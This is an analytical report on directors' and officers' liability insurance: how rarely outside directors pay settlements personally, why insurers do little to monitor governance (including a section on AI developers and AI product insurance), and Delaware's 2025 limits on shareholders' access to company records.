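| Enron | Securities and pensions | $14.5 million | Company bankrupt, insurance too small for the claim |
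| Ramtek | Securities | $300,000 plus legal fees | Company insolvent, no insurance |
| Baldwin-United | Securities | Legal fees | Company insolvent, no insurance |
| Fuqua | Derivative, over a conflict of interest | Undisclosed | Insurer bankrupt, and the law barred the company from paying |

### Why a broker counts only one case

Woodruff Sawyer's count of "exactly one instance" covers only suits for breach of fiduciary duty. It leaves out securities and pension suits, so it excludes WorldCom, Enron and most of the smaller cases.

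The broker does not name the one case it mentions, but *Van Gorkom* is the obvious candidate. The broker dates the case to 45 years ago, which fits the 1980 sale of Trans Union better than the court's 1985 decision.

Even on the narrower definition, a count of one looks too low. Fuqua was a suit for breach of duty against the directors of a Delaware company, and some of the outside directors paid. The broker could easily have missed it, because nobody disclosed the payments and the researchers learned of them through interviews. The study also includes the creditors' suit mentioned above, in which several outside directors of a non-Delaware company paid a total of $300,000 to $400,000.

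The broker appears to count only *Van Gorkom* and to leave out Fuqua. Fuqua is more relevant to a director facing an oversight claim, because it was a derivative suit, as oversight suits are, and *Van Gorkom* was not.

### Tesla and the return of directors' pay

Tesla's directors paid personally towards a $735 million settlement in 2023, the largest on The D&O Diary's list. The suit was over their own compensation, so the settlement is a bad guide to what directors pay for failures of oversight.

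A director can normally afford to return excessive pay because the amount depends on what he or she received, and can often do so by surrendering options instead of finding cash. Insurers resist covering these repayments because coverage would let the director keep the benefit at the insurer's expense. A plaintiff therefore has good reason to demand the money from the director.

In an oversight case, the directors have usually gained nothing from the failure. The damages depend on the company's loss, which may be thousands of times the directors' fees, and the insurance is usually worth more than anything the plaintiffs could collect from the directors themselves. Paying $2 million towards an oversight settlement would come out of a director's savings, whereas a director who returns $5 million of excess options is roughly where he or she would have been without them. An estimate of exposure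 to an oversight claim should therefore exclude Tesla, which was a case about excess pay.

In two of the study's 13 cases, a director also returned a benefit. Frank Walsh, an outside director of the conglomerate Tyco, had to give up a $20 million fee he had secretly received for introducing Tyco to a company it bought. He also paid a $2.5 million fine. At Lone Star Steakhouse, directors had lowered the exercise price of their own stock options, and one of them repaid his gains.

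Executives and controlling shareholders pay more often than outside directors, partly because they are more likely to have benefited. In 2007 defendants in a suit over the timing of stock options at UnitedHealth gave up options and other rights with a nominal value of about $900 million. In 2009 a court ordered Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, to pay $2.876 billion in a derivative suit. Neither figure shows how much cash each company received.

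Executives are also closer to the misconduct, so plaintiffs can more easily prove that they knew about it. The founder of Symbol Technologies, who had been chief executive during part of an alleged fraud, paid $4 million towards a settlement in 2004. But *How Protective is D&O Insurance in Securities Class Actions?* (Klausner, Hegland and Goforth, 2013) found that officers rarely contributed to settlements, even when the Securities and Exchange Commission had seriously penalised them for the same misconduct.

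### Payments since 2006

The clearest later example of outside directors paying is Peregrine Systems, a software company that went bankrupt in 2002 after an accounting fraud. Black and colleagues had included it among their 13 cases because its directors were paying legal fees that they seemed unlikely to recover in full. Six former directors later settled the investors' claims for $55.95 million, according to Mondaq (2009). Insurers contributed, but industry experts believed much of the money came from one or more directors personally. If the directors paid even half of the settlement, they paid more than WorldCom's directors did.

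Peregrine was another securities case against the directors of a bankrupt company. No outside director is known to have paid towards any of the large oversight settlements since 2006, although the source of the money in the Cardinal Health and Walmart settlements is unconfirmed. Yet the cost of derivative settlements rose between 2005 and 2023, according to *The Rise of Shareholder Derivative Actions* by Senior, Sharkey and Norton, which uses the broker Gallagher's records.

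Public records reveal large payments much more reliably than small ones. Only five of the 13 cases in the 2006 study could have been found through news reports. If each later payment had the same chance of becoming public, three payments would have a 23% chance of all staying hidden. In the largest of the hidden cases, several directors each paid a mid-six-figure sum. Other directors could have since paid similar amounts without attracting attention, especially at small companies that went bankrupt.

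In 2005, *Outside Directors' Liability* reported only one shareholder suit before WorldCom and Enron in which outside directors had paid towards a settlement. The full study, published a year later after more interviews, listed several more. Nobody appears to have repeated those interviews for the years since, and the study never covered private companies. So it is reasonable to conclude that personal payments in oversight suits are very rare, but not that there have been none.

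### A test for personal payment

Black and colleagues call the conditions behind the WorldCom and Enron payments a "perfect storm". First, the company is insolvent, and the expected damages exceed what it and its insurers can pay. Second, the suit includes a large section 11 claim or an unusually strong claim of securities fraud. Third, at least some of the people at fault are rich enough to be worth pursuing. A plaintiff who wants to make an example of the directors can then make them pay personally without sacrificing much of the recovery. This may work even if one condition is slightly weaker.

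For a Delaware oversight claim, the test needs some changes:

| Question | How to answer it for an oversight claim |
|---|---|
| Is the company insolvent? | For the settlement, treat the answer as yes, because even a solvent company may not pay it. For legal costs, check whether the company can still pay. |
| Is the insurance inadequate? | Compare the cover left when the case settles with what the plaintiffs could expect to win. Discount any layer whose insurer is disputing the claim or may fail. |
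| Is the plaintiff determined to get personal money? | Look at what the plaintiff has demanded in this case and in earlier ones. A bankruptcy trustee may also press hard if creditors have few other sources of money. |
| Do the directors have wealth that a court could reach? | Leave out protected assets, such as some homes and retirement accounts. |
| Is the claim strong enough to take to trial? | Ask whether it has survived a motion to dismiss, and whether there is evidence that each outside director knowingly neglected a duty. |

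The first answer makes a derivative suit look more dangerous than a securities suit, but the last makes it look safer. Black and colleagues thought an oversight claim would almost never be strong enough to worry a well-insured director. They were writing thirteen years before *Marchand*, and several claims have survived motions to dismiss since then, but many still fail. In 2026 Boeing's directors won dismissal of a suit over the door panel that blew out of a 737 Max in 2024, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*.

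A director normally needs to worry about paying personally only if the answer to all five questions is yes, or close to it. Meta's leaders, for example, had plenty of wealth that the plaintiffs could have reached, but the plaintiffs accepted a sum that the insurers could pay. However, if neither the company nor an insurer will cover a director's legal costs, the director may end up paying even if the claim is weak and the plaintiff doesn't want to make an example of anyone.

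Suppose that $10 million of insurance is left, that a trial would use up $6 million of it, and that the directors have $30 million a court could reach. Suppose also that the plaintiffs have an even chance of winning a judgment large enough to take everything that remains. A trial would be worth $17 million to them on average, so they can credibly refuse the $10 million and demand that the directors add their own money. If $100 million of insurance were left, the same trial would be worth $62 million on average, and the plaintiffs would do better to settle for the insurance.

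## Whether insurers discipline the companies they insure

Insurers pay for nearly all large oversight settlements, so they have a financial reason to prevent the failures behind them. If they charged badly supervised companies more, demanded precautions and turned away the worst risks, boards would feel some pressure even though directors kept their own money. Interviews with people in the industry suggest that insurers try to judge how well a company is run before selling it a policy. After the sale, they do almost nothing to change how the company is run.

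### The case for insurers as monitors

Insurance can make people less careful because someone else will bear the loss. Economists call this moral hazard, and insurers in other fields have ways to limit it. Property insurers inspect buildings and require fire precautions, and car insurers give discounts for safe driving. Miazad (2024), in *D&O Insurers as Climate Governance Monitors*, describes renewed interest in insurers as private regulators, with scholars hoping that insurers can improve cybersecurity or reduce police brutality.

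Clifford Holderness applied the idea to directors' insurance in 1990, arguing that insurers monitor companies by examining their governance before offering cover. Noel O'Sullivan's *Insuring the Agents* (1997) treated insurance as one of several ways to control managers, alongside outside directors and managers' own shareholdings.

There were good reasons to expect insurers to discipline the companies they insure. An insurer risks its own capital on its judgement, whereas a consultant who gives bad governance advice loses some business at most. Its underwriters, who decide whether to offer a policy and at what price, see confidential information that ordinary investors do not. Directors also care whether they are insured. In a 2005 survey cited by Baker and Griffith, directors at about half of the for-profit companies had asked about their cover.

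Monitoring would also help explain why shareholders accept the cost of Sides B and C, which protect the company rather than its directors. An investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies can absorb a lawsuit against one of them without insurance, and premiums include the insurer's expenses and profit. Such an investor might still benefit overall if the insurer improved how the company was run. Baker and Griffith (2006), in *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance*, list this among the reasons in economic theory to expect insurers to monitor.

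Insurers do not have to watch a company closely to limit moral hazard. Romano (1989) pointed out in *What Went Wrong With Directors' and Officers' Liability Insurance?* that they can adjust the policy's terms or leave the policyholder to bear part of each loss.

Insurers changed their terms sharply in the mid-1980s. In the first quarter of 1985, premiums rose in 93% of renewals, by about 190% on average, and some directors reportedly resigned when their companies lost cover. Insurers can therefore get a board's attention, but raising premiums for nearly every company does not single out the badly run ones.

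The larger deductibles of the 1980s also fell on companies rather than directors. According to Romano, corporate deductibles rose as claims increased, but those on directors' personal cover did not. Deductibles on personal cover were a simple way to make directors bear part of a loss, but insurers almost never used them. By 2005, 98% of the American buyers in the survey used by Baker and Griffith had no deductible on Side A.

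Companies also got round existing insurers by forming their own. By 1986, these new insurers were collecting about half of the premiums for the upper layers of cover and more than a quarter of those for primary policies. This made a refusal of cover by existing insurers less of a threat.

### What underwriters look at

Law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith studied how insurers underwrite this coverage in practice. They interviewed 41 people between late 2004 and early 2006, including 21 underwriters at 14 companies, six brokers, three actuaries and four corporate risk managers who buy the insurance. They also attended six industry conferences. Their later book, *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), drew on more than 100 interviews, including some with lawyers who bring and defend shareholder suits.

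The professors found the first group through leaders of an underwriters' association and then through recommendations, so it was not a random sample. Underwriters also have an interest in making their work sound rigorous. But a small number of interviews could cover much of the market, because two insurers, AIG and Chubb, collected more than half the premiums. People on both sides of the sale also gave broadly consistent accounts.

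Underwriters start with a written application and public information, then meet senior managers, usually under a confidentiality agreement. Since 1996, one leading insurer had kept a database of directors and officers whom investors had sued, which its chief underwriter compared to a driving record. His staff also reviewed about 55 financial ratios.

The underwriters told Baker and Griffith that culture and character mattered at least as much as formal features such as the number of independent directors. Culture meant the company's incentives and controls, including how executives were paid and whether employees followed the written rules. Character mostly meant whether the top managers were arrogant or unusually fond of risk. One actuary thought a chief executive's speeding tickets could be more informative than the company's balance sheet.

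Another underwriter asked a manufacturer's chief financial officer whether the company had ever polluted an aquifer. "It was a small aquifer," the officer replied, and explained why the contamination didn't matter. The underwriter took this as a sign that the officer would decide for himself how the law ought to apply.

A document that brokers used to prepare clients for these meetings included questions close to the legal test for an oversight claim, such as how bad news travels upwards and whether the board hears about important developments as they happen. Blue Bell's directors, who had no routine for receiving food safety reports, would have struggled to answer them well.

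Most of the scrutiny, though, concerned whether a company might mislead its investors, because securities class actions were by far the largest risk under these policies. Underwriters repeatedly brought up the rules for recording revenue, since a mistake there can force a company to correct its accounts and lead to a lawsuit. Even an underwriter who did all this well could learn very little about an aircraft's flight control software.

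### How little the price depends on governance

Insurers began with a simple formula based on the company's market value, usually combined with its industry and often with the volatility of its share price. Underwriters then adjusted the price for everything else they had learned. One broker thought these adjustments could raise or lower the price by about 40%. At the insurer with the most quantitative method, a very poor governance score raised the price by 10% to 20%.

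A surcharge on directors' insurance is small compared with the size of the business. If a company with $20 billion in annual revenue normally paid $4 million for this insurance, a 20% surcharge would cost it $800,000, or 0.004% of revenue. If poor supervision also added one percentage point to its yearly chance of a $180 million oversight settlement, its expected settlement costs would rise by $1.8 million a year, more than twice the surcharge. The company pays the whole surcharge, so directors bear the cost only as shareholders.

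Competition shrinks the difference in premiums further, because an underwriter who charges far more than rivals for a risky company loses the sale. One underwriter complained that when insurance is cheap and insurers are chasing business, whoever asks hard questions is considered last. A broker said that one insurer would offer a very good deal on a difficult company at the end of the month if its underwriters had not yet met their sales target.

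The first interviews took place when premiums, which had soared after Enron and WorldCom, were only beginning to fall, so the professors met underwriters who were being unusually careful. They warned that the underwriters' interest in governance might fade as competition returned, and one broker told them it was already fading.

In their 2007 article, Baker and Griffith thought the price might contain enough information about governance to be useful to investors, even if it was too small to change behaviour. They were more pessimistic in the book. The D&O Diary, whose author was one of their interviewees, summarises their conclusion as being that premiums do not influence conduct, because they are a small part of a company's costs and riskier companies pay only slightly more than safer ones. *Failed Governance* (2018), a comment on the book, makes the stronger claim that they found premiums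 do not vary with risk. The interviews support the weaker claim, that insurers try to charge for risk but the resulting price differences are too small and inconsistent to discipline anyone.

Even a perfect underwriter would charge only for losses the insurer might have to pay. Boeing's directors' insurance came to less than 3% of what the company lost over the 737 Max. An accurate premium would have reflected only that small part of the company's loss and none of the harm to the people who died.

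### Why insurers stop watching after the sale

Baker and Griffith found that insurers neither monitored a company's governance during the policy nor managed the cost of its defence after a claim. In The D&O Diary's *Why Aren't D & O Insurers Better Corporate Governance Monitors?* (2006), the former head of a directors' insurance business explains why it failed. The business was founded on the idea that it could attract customers by helping them avoid lawsuits. But companies wanted to buy their insurance quickly, and they didn't use even free advice as long as one competitor offered similar cover without the extra work. Some of the companies' lawyers saw the advice as competition for their own services, or suspected a trick that would let the insurer deny a claim later.

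The insurer also couldn't offer a discount large enough to persuade companies to make reforms, since a rival would match it without asking for any. Insurance executives who thought of their business as high-volume and low-skill did not want to pay for good advisers. Finally, the benefits were uncertain because, unlike a sprinkler that puts out a fire, the recommendations might not prevent a loss. A company can follow all of them and still be sued when its whole industry falls out of favour.

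Splitting cover among the insurers in a tower makes monitoring even less worthwhile. In late 2005, most insurers offered no more than $10 million of cover to one company, and few offered more than $25 million. Suppose ten insurers each provide a $25 million layer and there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster that uses up all of them. A specialist who could halve that chance would save the group $1.25 million a year on average. But an insurer that paid for the specialist on its own would save only $125,000 of that, and the other nine would each save as much without paying, so it probably wouldn't hire one.

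The ten insurers could share the cost of the specialist, or the company could pay it directly. But managers choose the policy, so either arrangement would require managers who want an insurer to monitor them. Shareholders might prefer a policy with strict conditions, while managers get more protection and less interference from one without them. Baker and Griffith attribute the lack of monitoring partly to this conflict of interest.

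Insurers also have limited expertise. One underwriter told the professors that a financial analyst follows a couple of dozen companies at most, while an underwriter may look at that many in a month. A law firm that already advises the board knows far more about the company. Its advice is also normally confidential, so the company can talk to the firm without creating evidence for a future plaintiff, an assurance it doesn't have with its insurer.

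Insurers could still discipline directors after a disaster by disputing coverage, paying less where there was evidence of serious wrongdoing and leaving the defendants to pay the rest. The book found that they have some power to do this, but not much. The defendants run their own defence, and an insurer takes a serious risk if it refuses to settle a large case. In the Boeing and Meta cases, the insurers paid the whole settlement, whatever they may have argued in private.

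The D&O Diary's *A Critique of Requiring Mandatory D&O Insurer Rotation* (2020) discusses a proposal by Andrew Verstein, another law professor, to disrupt these relationships by requiring companies to change insurers periodically. A new insurer might notice problems that the old one had learned to ignore, but it would still be competing for the sale and have only one layer of the tower at stake.

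### Do insured managers make worse decisions?

Weak monitoring matters less if insurance does not change behaviour. The best-known evidence that insurance changes behaviour comes from Canada, where listed companies must disclose their directors' insurance. *Directors' and officers' liability insurance and acquisition outcomes* (Lin, Officer and Zou, 2011) examines 709 acquisitions by 278 large Canadian companies between 2002 and 2008. About 72% of the buyers had the insurance.

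In the five days around the announcement of an acquisition, the share prices of buyers without directors' and officers' insurance rose by an average of 1.42% more than expected from the wider market's movement, compared with 0.32% for buyers with it. For a company worth C$1 billion, that is a difference of C$11 million. Across insured and uninsured buyers together, a one-standard-deviation increase in cover relative to market value was associated with a return about 1.25 to 1.45 percentage points lower, after adjusting for features of the deal and the buyer.

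Insured buyers also seemed to overpay. They offered an average of 47.6% above the target's share price four weeks earlier, compared with 22.9% for uninsured buyers. Many targets were private companies with no share price, so this comparison covers only about 160 deals. Lin and colleagues also found that companies with more cover tended to perform worse after the merger. These findings fit the theory that managers who are safe from lawsuits take less care with shareholders' money.

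Managers choose how much insurance to buy, and a chief executive who plans an expensive and doubtful acquisition has good reason to increase the cover first. Insurance and bad acquisitions would then be correlated even if the insurance had no effect on anyone's decisions. A weak board might also cause both, by approving generous cover and poor deals.

Lin and colleagues tried to deal with this by adjusting for the quality of the managers, competition in the industry, and the shares held by insiders and institutions, which left 554 deals in one of their main comparisons. They also used the typical amount of insurance in each company's industry to predict the company's own cover. They reasoned that a company buys more insurance when its rivals do, because they compete for the same executives, but that the rivals' insurance should not otherwise affect the company's acquisitions. The results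 held up in both tests.

The second test is clever but not conclusive, because an industry that attracts many lawsuits may both buy more insurance and be a bad place to make acquisitions. Another problem, which the study acknowledges, is that uninsured directors may be too cautious. If they accept only the best deals, their average return will look good even though they turn down other deals that would have made money. The study therefore can't show whether insurance helps or hurts shareholders overall.

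An earlier American study shows how easily the causation could run the other way. Chalmers, Dann and Harford (2002) found that, among 72 companies going public, those that bought more directors' insurance had lower share returns over the next three years. Managers who know that their shares are overpriced can expect angry investors later, so they buy more cover, which then predicts the low returns without causing them.

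The evidence for benefits is thinner. Lin and colleagues cite a 1987 study that found share prices rose slightly after New York companies announced they were buying the insurance, but it covered only 11 announcements, too few to settle much. It is also plausible that insurance helps companies recruit good directors, reduces the extra pay executives would want for bearing legal risk, and makes bankruptcy less likely. These benefits could outweigh some careless acquisitions.

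A change in the law offers a cleaner test than a company's choice of insurance. In 2001 Nevada changed its law so that, by default, directors and officers would be personally liable for a breach of duty only if it involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. *Litigation Risk and Agency Costs* (Dain Donelson and Christopher Yust, 2014) compared Nevada companies with others before and after the change, and found that the Nevada companies declined in value and operating performance relative to the rest. Because the companies had not all chosen the new rule, the decline is harder to explain by bad managers having bought themselves more protection.

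But the Nevada study also has limits, because Nevada tends to attract small and risky companies, which may have reacted differently to the stock market slump and accounting reforms of the same period. In *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value?* (2018), Ofer Eldar found that Nevada law could benefit small companies with few institutional investors and high insider ownership. The effects of Nevada law have become a more pressing question as companies move from Delaware to states such as Nevada and Texas, a shift that Hinshaw & Culbertson's *D&O Liability and Coverage Updated Insurance Trends, Developments and Decisions in 2026* (2026) lists among the year's main trends.

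Both kinds of study provide only indirect evidence about oversight claims. An acquisition is a deliberate decision that managers may make for their own benefit, while an oversight failure usually involves neglect. Nevada changed directors' liability, not their insurance. And since almost every American public company has directors' insurance, researchers have no good group of uninsured boards whose safety records they could compare with those of insured boards.

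The D&O Diary doubts that the insurance encourages misconduct at all. It argues that managers do not think about their cover before acting, and that they fear prosecutors, regulators and public disgrace much more than a lawsuit that an insurer will pay for. Its writer was working as an insurance broker at the time, but the argument is reasonable. It also implies that removing the insurance would not make shareholder suits much of a deterrent, because managers who never think about their cover are probably not thinking much about the suits either.

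### Could AI give insurers a stronger reason to act?

Miazad argues that insurers may start monitoring when a risk threatens their whole business. Climate change is such a risk because it increases claims on many kinds of policy and damages the investments that insurers make with their premiums. An insurer may therefore care about an oil company's decisions far more than its share of that company's directors' insurance would suggest.

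In her interviews, Miazad found insurers beginning to raise climate risk in their meetings with companies. The broker Marsh had also set up a scheme in which law firms review clients' environmental, social and governance policies, which gives insurers access to some of the expertise they lack. Miazad says these practices are at a very early stage and openly favours expanding them, so her article is better evidence that monitoring could develop than that it already works.

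Cooperation among insurers has been fragile as well. A group of about thirty insurers promised to cut the emissions linked to their underwriting and investments to net zero by 2050. It disbanded in April 2024 after several large members left under pressure from Republican politicians, who said such alliances broke antitrust law. Insurers that agreed to impose common safety conditions on AI developers might face the same accusation.

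AI, like climate change, can expose an insurer to losses on many policies at once. The insurer of an AI developer's directors may also insure hospitals, banks and factories that use the developer's model. A flaw that harmed many of them at once could lead to claims on dozens of policies. That gives the insurer more reason to ask about the developer's safety testing than a single $25 million layer of directors' coverage would.

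Insurers also have a reason to exclude AI from their policies, because doing so costs less than learning how to evaluate an AI developer. Some have already written exclusions for directors' policies. An insurer with a complete exclusion doesn't pay for AI-related claims under that policy, so it has no reason to monitor the company's AI risks. Generative AI companies have had difficulty buying directors' insurance, which could in principle push them to improve, but they would need to know which improvements would earn them better terms.

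An AI developer's premium may depend little on safety. Underwriters dislike rapid growth, because a share price that rises fast can collapse, and investors sue when it does. One broker told Baker and Griffith that insurers "do not want the hockey stick", meaning a sudden upturn in a graph of earnings. A fast-growing AI company could therefore pay a high premium even if it tests its models carefully, and get only a small discount for testing them better.

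Underwriters could easily adapt their usual questions to AI developers. They could ask whether the board sees the results of dangerous-capability tests before a model's release, who can delay the release, and what happened the last time an employee raised a serious concern. A developer that could not answer would be a poor risk to insure against oversight claims, and probably a danger to other people too.

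An insurer wants to avoid paying claims, which is different from avoiding accidents. In *Stone v. Ritter*, evidence of a compliance programme protected the directors even though the programme had failed. An insurer could sensibly give a discount for such evidence. A developer might then hold more meetings and keep better minutes without making its models any safer.

Insurers also have difficulty learning whether their conditions prevent very rare disasters. At the time of the interviews, a public company had roughly a 2% chance of a shareholder class action in a given year, which gave insurers a steady supply of cases to learn from. Oversight claims that reach a large settlement are much rarer. An insurer could cover AI developers for ten years without seeing one, and would have no way of knowing whether its conditions had worked or it had been lucky.

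### Insurance for AI products and the lesson from cyber insurance

Most proposals to use insurers as AI safety monitors concern product insurance, which pays for harm that an AI product causes to customers or other people, rather than directors' insurance. Anat Lior proposed in 2022 that such insurance could help regulate AI, as Miazad notes. A product insurer has a direct interest in safety because it pays for this harm, whereas a directors' insurer pays only if investors sue over the harm's consequences for the company.

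The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, is trying to put this into practice for AI agents. Its standard, AIUC-1, includes requirements for security, safety, reliability and data protection. An auditor tests an agent against the standard, and the results help insurers decide whether to cover it. This addresses several problems that defeated monitoring in directors' insurance. Insurers can use the expertise in the standard instead of each developing their own, and developers have a commercial reason to cooperate because certification may reassure their customers.

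In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers discipline the companies they insure. They point to cyber insurance, which people once expected to raise security standards across the economy. Cyber insurers struggled to find out which precautions worked, partly because they had poor data on past attacks. Lawyers often run the investigation after a breach and keep the findings confidential to protect their client in court, so even the company's own insurer may learn little from it.

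Cyber insurers did have some success in disciplining the companies they insure. After ransomware losses rose sharply around 2020, many began to require multi-factor authentication, which makes a stolen password much less useful. That precaution was cheap, easy to check and aimed at a frequent cause of claims. AI product insurers may find similar precautions against everyday failures, such as an agent that leaks customers' data or promises refunds it should not. Finding precautions against a catastrophe that has never happened will be much harder.

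Product insurance could also increase total harm, even if it makes each product safer. Kenneth Abraham and Schwarcz have argued that insurance exists to help people take useful risks, so it is unlikely to reduce losses below what they would be without insurance. If certification cut each agent's accident rate by 30% but led companies to use twice as many agents, there would be 40% more accidents. The extra agents might well be worth having, but their usefulness would be a poor reason to rely on insurers for safety.

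A product policy and an AIUC-1 audit do not replace directors' insurance, because neither would pay an oversight settlement. However, directors who received regular audit reports and acted on them would have good evidence that they had tried to supervise the company. If the board ignored a report of a serious danger, plaintiffs would ask for that report early, as evidence against the directors.

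## Costs insurance does not cover, and proposals to make directors pay a share

If insurers pay the settlement and do little to change how the company is run, an oversight suit can deter directors only through losses that no policy covers. Black and colleagues, who found that outside directors rarely pay, thought the main threats to a director who performs poorly were lost time, aggravation and damage to reputation. In *Director Liability Protection and the Quality of Independent Directors*, Masulis, Shen and Zou (2024) add that a long case may reduce a director's chances of other board seats, and note that standard policies do not cover such losses.

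### What a suit costs a fully insured director

Insurance does not cover the time a director spends on a lawsuit. Lawyers can write the briefs, but the director has to hand over emails and prepare for and attend a deposition (questioning under oath before trial). The suit against Meta's leaders lasted seven years before it settled on the second day of trial. If a director who earns $400,000 a year for 250 hours of board work, or $1,600 an hour, spends 200 hours on a case, the lost time is worth $320,000 at that rate.

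Few directors will lose that much, because most suits end before anyone has to testify. Careful directors can get caught up in long cases too, so the risk of such a loss gives directors less reason to supervise well than its size suggests.

Publicity may hurt directors more. When a Delaware judge refuses to dismiss an oversight claim, the published opinion describes what the directors allegedly knew and ignored. The opinion can therefore damage a director's reputation years before a court tests the allegations, which never happens if the case settles.

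Most derivative settlements include governance reforms, but the company pays for them. The reforms can still make a director's job more demanding, since a board that receives regular safety reports can't easily claim later that it didn't know about a problem. But they may not last. Boeing's safety reforms had to stay in place for only four or five years. A later board can drop such reforms when the term ends, and the plaintiffs' lawyers, who have already collected their fee, have little reason to check on them before then. A door panel blew out of a 737 Max about two years into Boeing's term, though one accident doesn't prove that the reforms failed, because nobody can count the accidents they prevented.

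### Lost board seats

The largest uninsured cost could be the loss of other directorships. A director who loses a seat paying $300,000 a year four years earlier than planned forgoes $1.2 million. Retired executives who have no other seats and want none do not face this cost.

Fich and Shivdasani (2007), in *Financial fraud, director reputation, and shareholder wealth*, studied outside directors of companies that faced class actions over financial fraud. The directors were no more likely than usual to leave the sued company's board, but they later held significantly fewer seats on other boards. They lost more seats when the alleged fraud was more serious and when they had more responsibility for catching it. Well-governed companies were the most likely to part with these directors, and the companies' share values rose when the directors left.

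This is good evidence that directors suffer some harm from a scandal, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the lawsuit. Every company in the sample had been sued, and a fraud that attracts a class action usually attracts journalists and regulators too. Directors lost more when the allegations were more serious, which is what one would expect if other companies were reacting to the fraud itself. A better test would compare similar scandals, only some of which led to suits. The study also concerns fraud on investors, and a director who missed a safety problem might get more or less sympathy.

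Much of the damage to a director's reputation would probably occur without a suit. The public knew about Boeing's crashes long before shareholders sued. A suit can add evidence about individuals, such as which directors received a warning and what they did next. Sometimes a regulator has already found that evidence, and Aneiros and Woody observe that oversight plaintiffs can build on regulators' work. When no regulator has found it, the suit's added effect on reputation depends on how much the shareholders can find out.

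### Delaware's 2025 limits on company records

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders inspect company records before they sue. Plaintiffs in oversight suits rely on it heavily because they must plead detailed facts about the board before they can get documents and testimony through discovery.

Companies complained that these inspections had become lawsuits. Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026) describes disputes that took months, particularly when shareholders wanted emails and texts rather than board papers. Delaware narrowed Section 220 in March 2025. Shareholders can now normally inspect only certain formal records, such as minutes, board meeting materials and questionnaires about directors' independence, and many of these categories go back only three years, according to *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Holmes, Crough and colleagues, 2025).

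Email is not on the list, so a shareholder who wants it must show a "compelling need" and prove, to a higher standard than before, that those particular messages are essential to the investigation. The change is smaller than it sounds because, as Morris James (2026) points out, informal material was already the exception under the old case law.

The new limits make it harder for a plaintiff to prove that directors ignored a warning if it reached them by text message. They are less of an obstacle to the other kind of oversight claim, that the board had no reporting system, because the plaintiff can still use the minutes. Years of minutes that never mention safety are strong evidence that the board never discussed it.

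The Delaware Court of Chancery's *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc* (2026) shows how hard it can be to get informal records. Shareholders were investigating the $12.3 billion sale of Dayforce, a payroll software company, and suspected that its chief executive had discussed his future job with the buyer before signing. The magistrate agreed that they had reason to investigate but refused them the informal messages. The court also held that the lack of separate minutes for some closed board sessions did not entitle the shareholders to emails or notes. Dayforce had to hand over only the financial forecasts that the board had seen.

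*Dayforce* concerned a merger, and the parties could still challenge the magistrate's report. But a board that discusses an alarming safety test in a closed session may hope for the same result. In an earlier Delaware Court of Chancery case, *Moran v. Unation, Inc* (2025), a shareholder who was a former chief executive won nearly everything he asked for, but only after the company failed to defend the case and the magistrate therefore took his allegations as true. A&O Shearman's *Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Interpreting Amended Section 220* reports that the magistrate read "compelling need" to mean that the records are pivotal and that the listed documents can't supply the same information.

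Another change helps directors by letting a company treat everything it produced in an inspection as part of the shareholder's complaint, so the judge can read whole documents rather than only the passages the plaintiffs quote. Holmes and colleagues, who are corporate defence lawyers, expect this to be particularly useful against oversight claims, where the parties often disagree about whether the board was monitoring a risk.

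Shareholders still need little evidence to begin investigating a company. In July 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court revived a demand to inspect Amazon's records over alleged anticompetitive conduct. It held that lawsuits and investigations could provide a credible basis for suspicion even before a final decision on the merits. In a case involving Paramount, a judge accepted news articles that relied on anonymous sources. The Delaware Supreme Court's March 2026 decision in that case addresses when such reporting can help a shareholder, according to McCarter & English's *A New Playbook for Books and Records Demands*.

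In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*, decided on 27 February 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the parts of the 2025 law that protect deals in which directors or controlling shareholders have a conflict of interest, and the application of those protections to past deals (Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026)). The court did not address the law's limits on records (Bucilla and Wright's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026)). The court in *Moran* had already noted that the challenge was aimed only at the other sections. The limits on records are therefore in force, but *Rutledge* doesn't settle whether they are constitutional.

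The 2025 law also strengthened the presumption that directors of listed companies are independent. *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144* (Simmerman, Sorrels and colleagues, 2026) describes a June 2026 decision in which a Delaware judge used the presumption to dismiss derivative claims over pay. The presumption should matter less in oversight cases, where plaintiffs mostly argue that directors cannot judge the claim fairly because they are too likely to be held liable themselves. It could still defeat a suit in which only a minority of the board faces that risk.

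Together, the changes probably make directors somewhat safer. Fewer embarrassing emails will appear in complaints, and some claims that depend on them will fail. If a claim survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs can still seek the emails in discovery.

### A compulsory uninsured share

Delaware could make directors pay by forbidding anyone to insure or reimburse a fixed share of each settlement. If the share were 1% and ten directors split it equally, a $180 million settlement would cost each of them $180,000. Legislators would have to amend section 145(g), which now permits full insurance.

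It is hard to decide what should trigger the payment. If directors pay only after a court finds bad faith, they will almost never pay, because these cases settle. Requiring payment after every settlement would charge some directors who did nothing wrong. It would also give directors a new reason to fight a weak claim to the end, or to offer the plaintiffs more of the insurers' money in return for being dropped from the suit. Applying the rule to everyone on the board at the time of the failure, whether or not the plaintiffs had sued them, would remove the reason to make that offer, but it would charge more innocent people.

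Germany's Stock Corporation Act requires a deductible in the insurance that a company buys for its management board. Each manager must pay at least 10% of a loss, up to a cap of at least one and a half times fixed annual pay. But managers can buy their own policies to cover the deductible, which defeats much of its purpose. The rule also doesn't apply to the supervisory board, whose members are the closest German equivalent of outside directors.

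### Disclosing the insurance and who paid

A rule could require companies to publish their directors' insurance limits and premiums every year, and to state after each settlement how much came from insurers, the company and each director. Shareholders would then know when directors had paid nothing, and could vote against them. A judge reviewing a settlement would also see how much of the insurance the plaintiffs had not collected, a figure that came out at Boeing because one shareholder asked for it.

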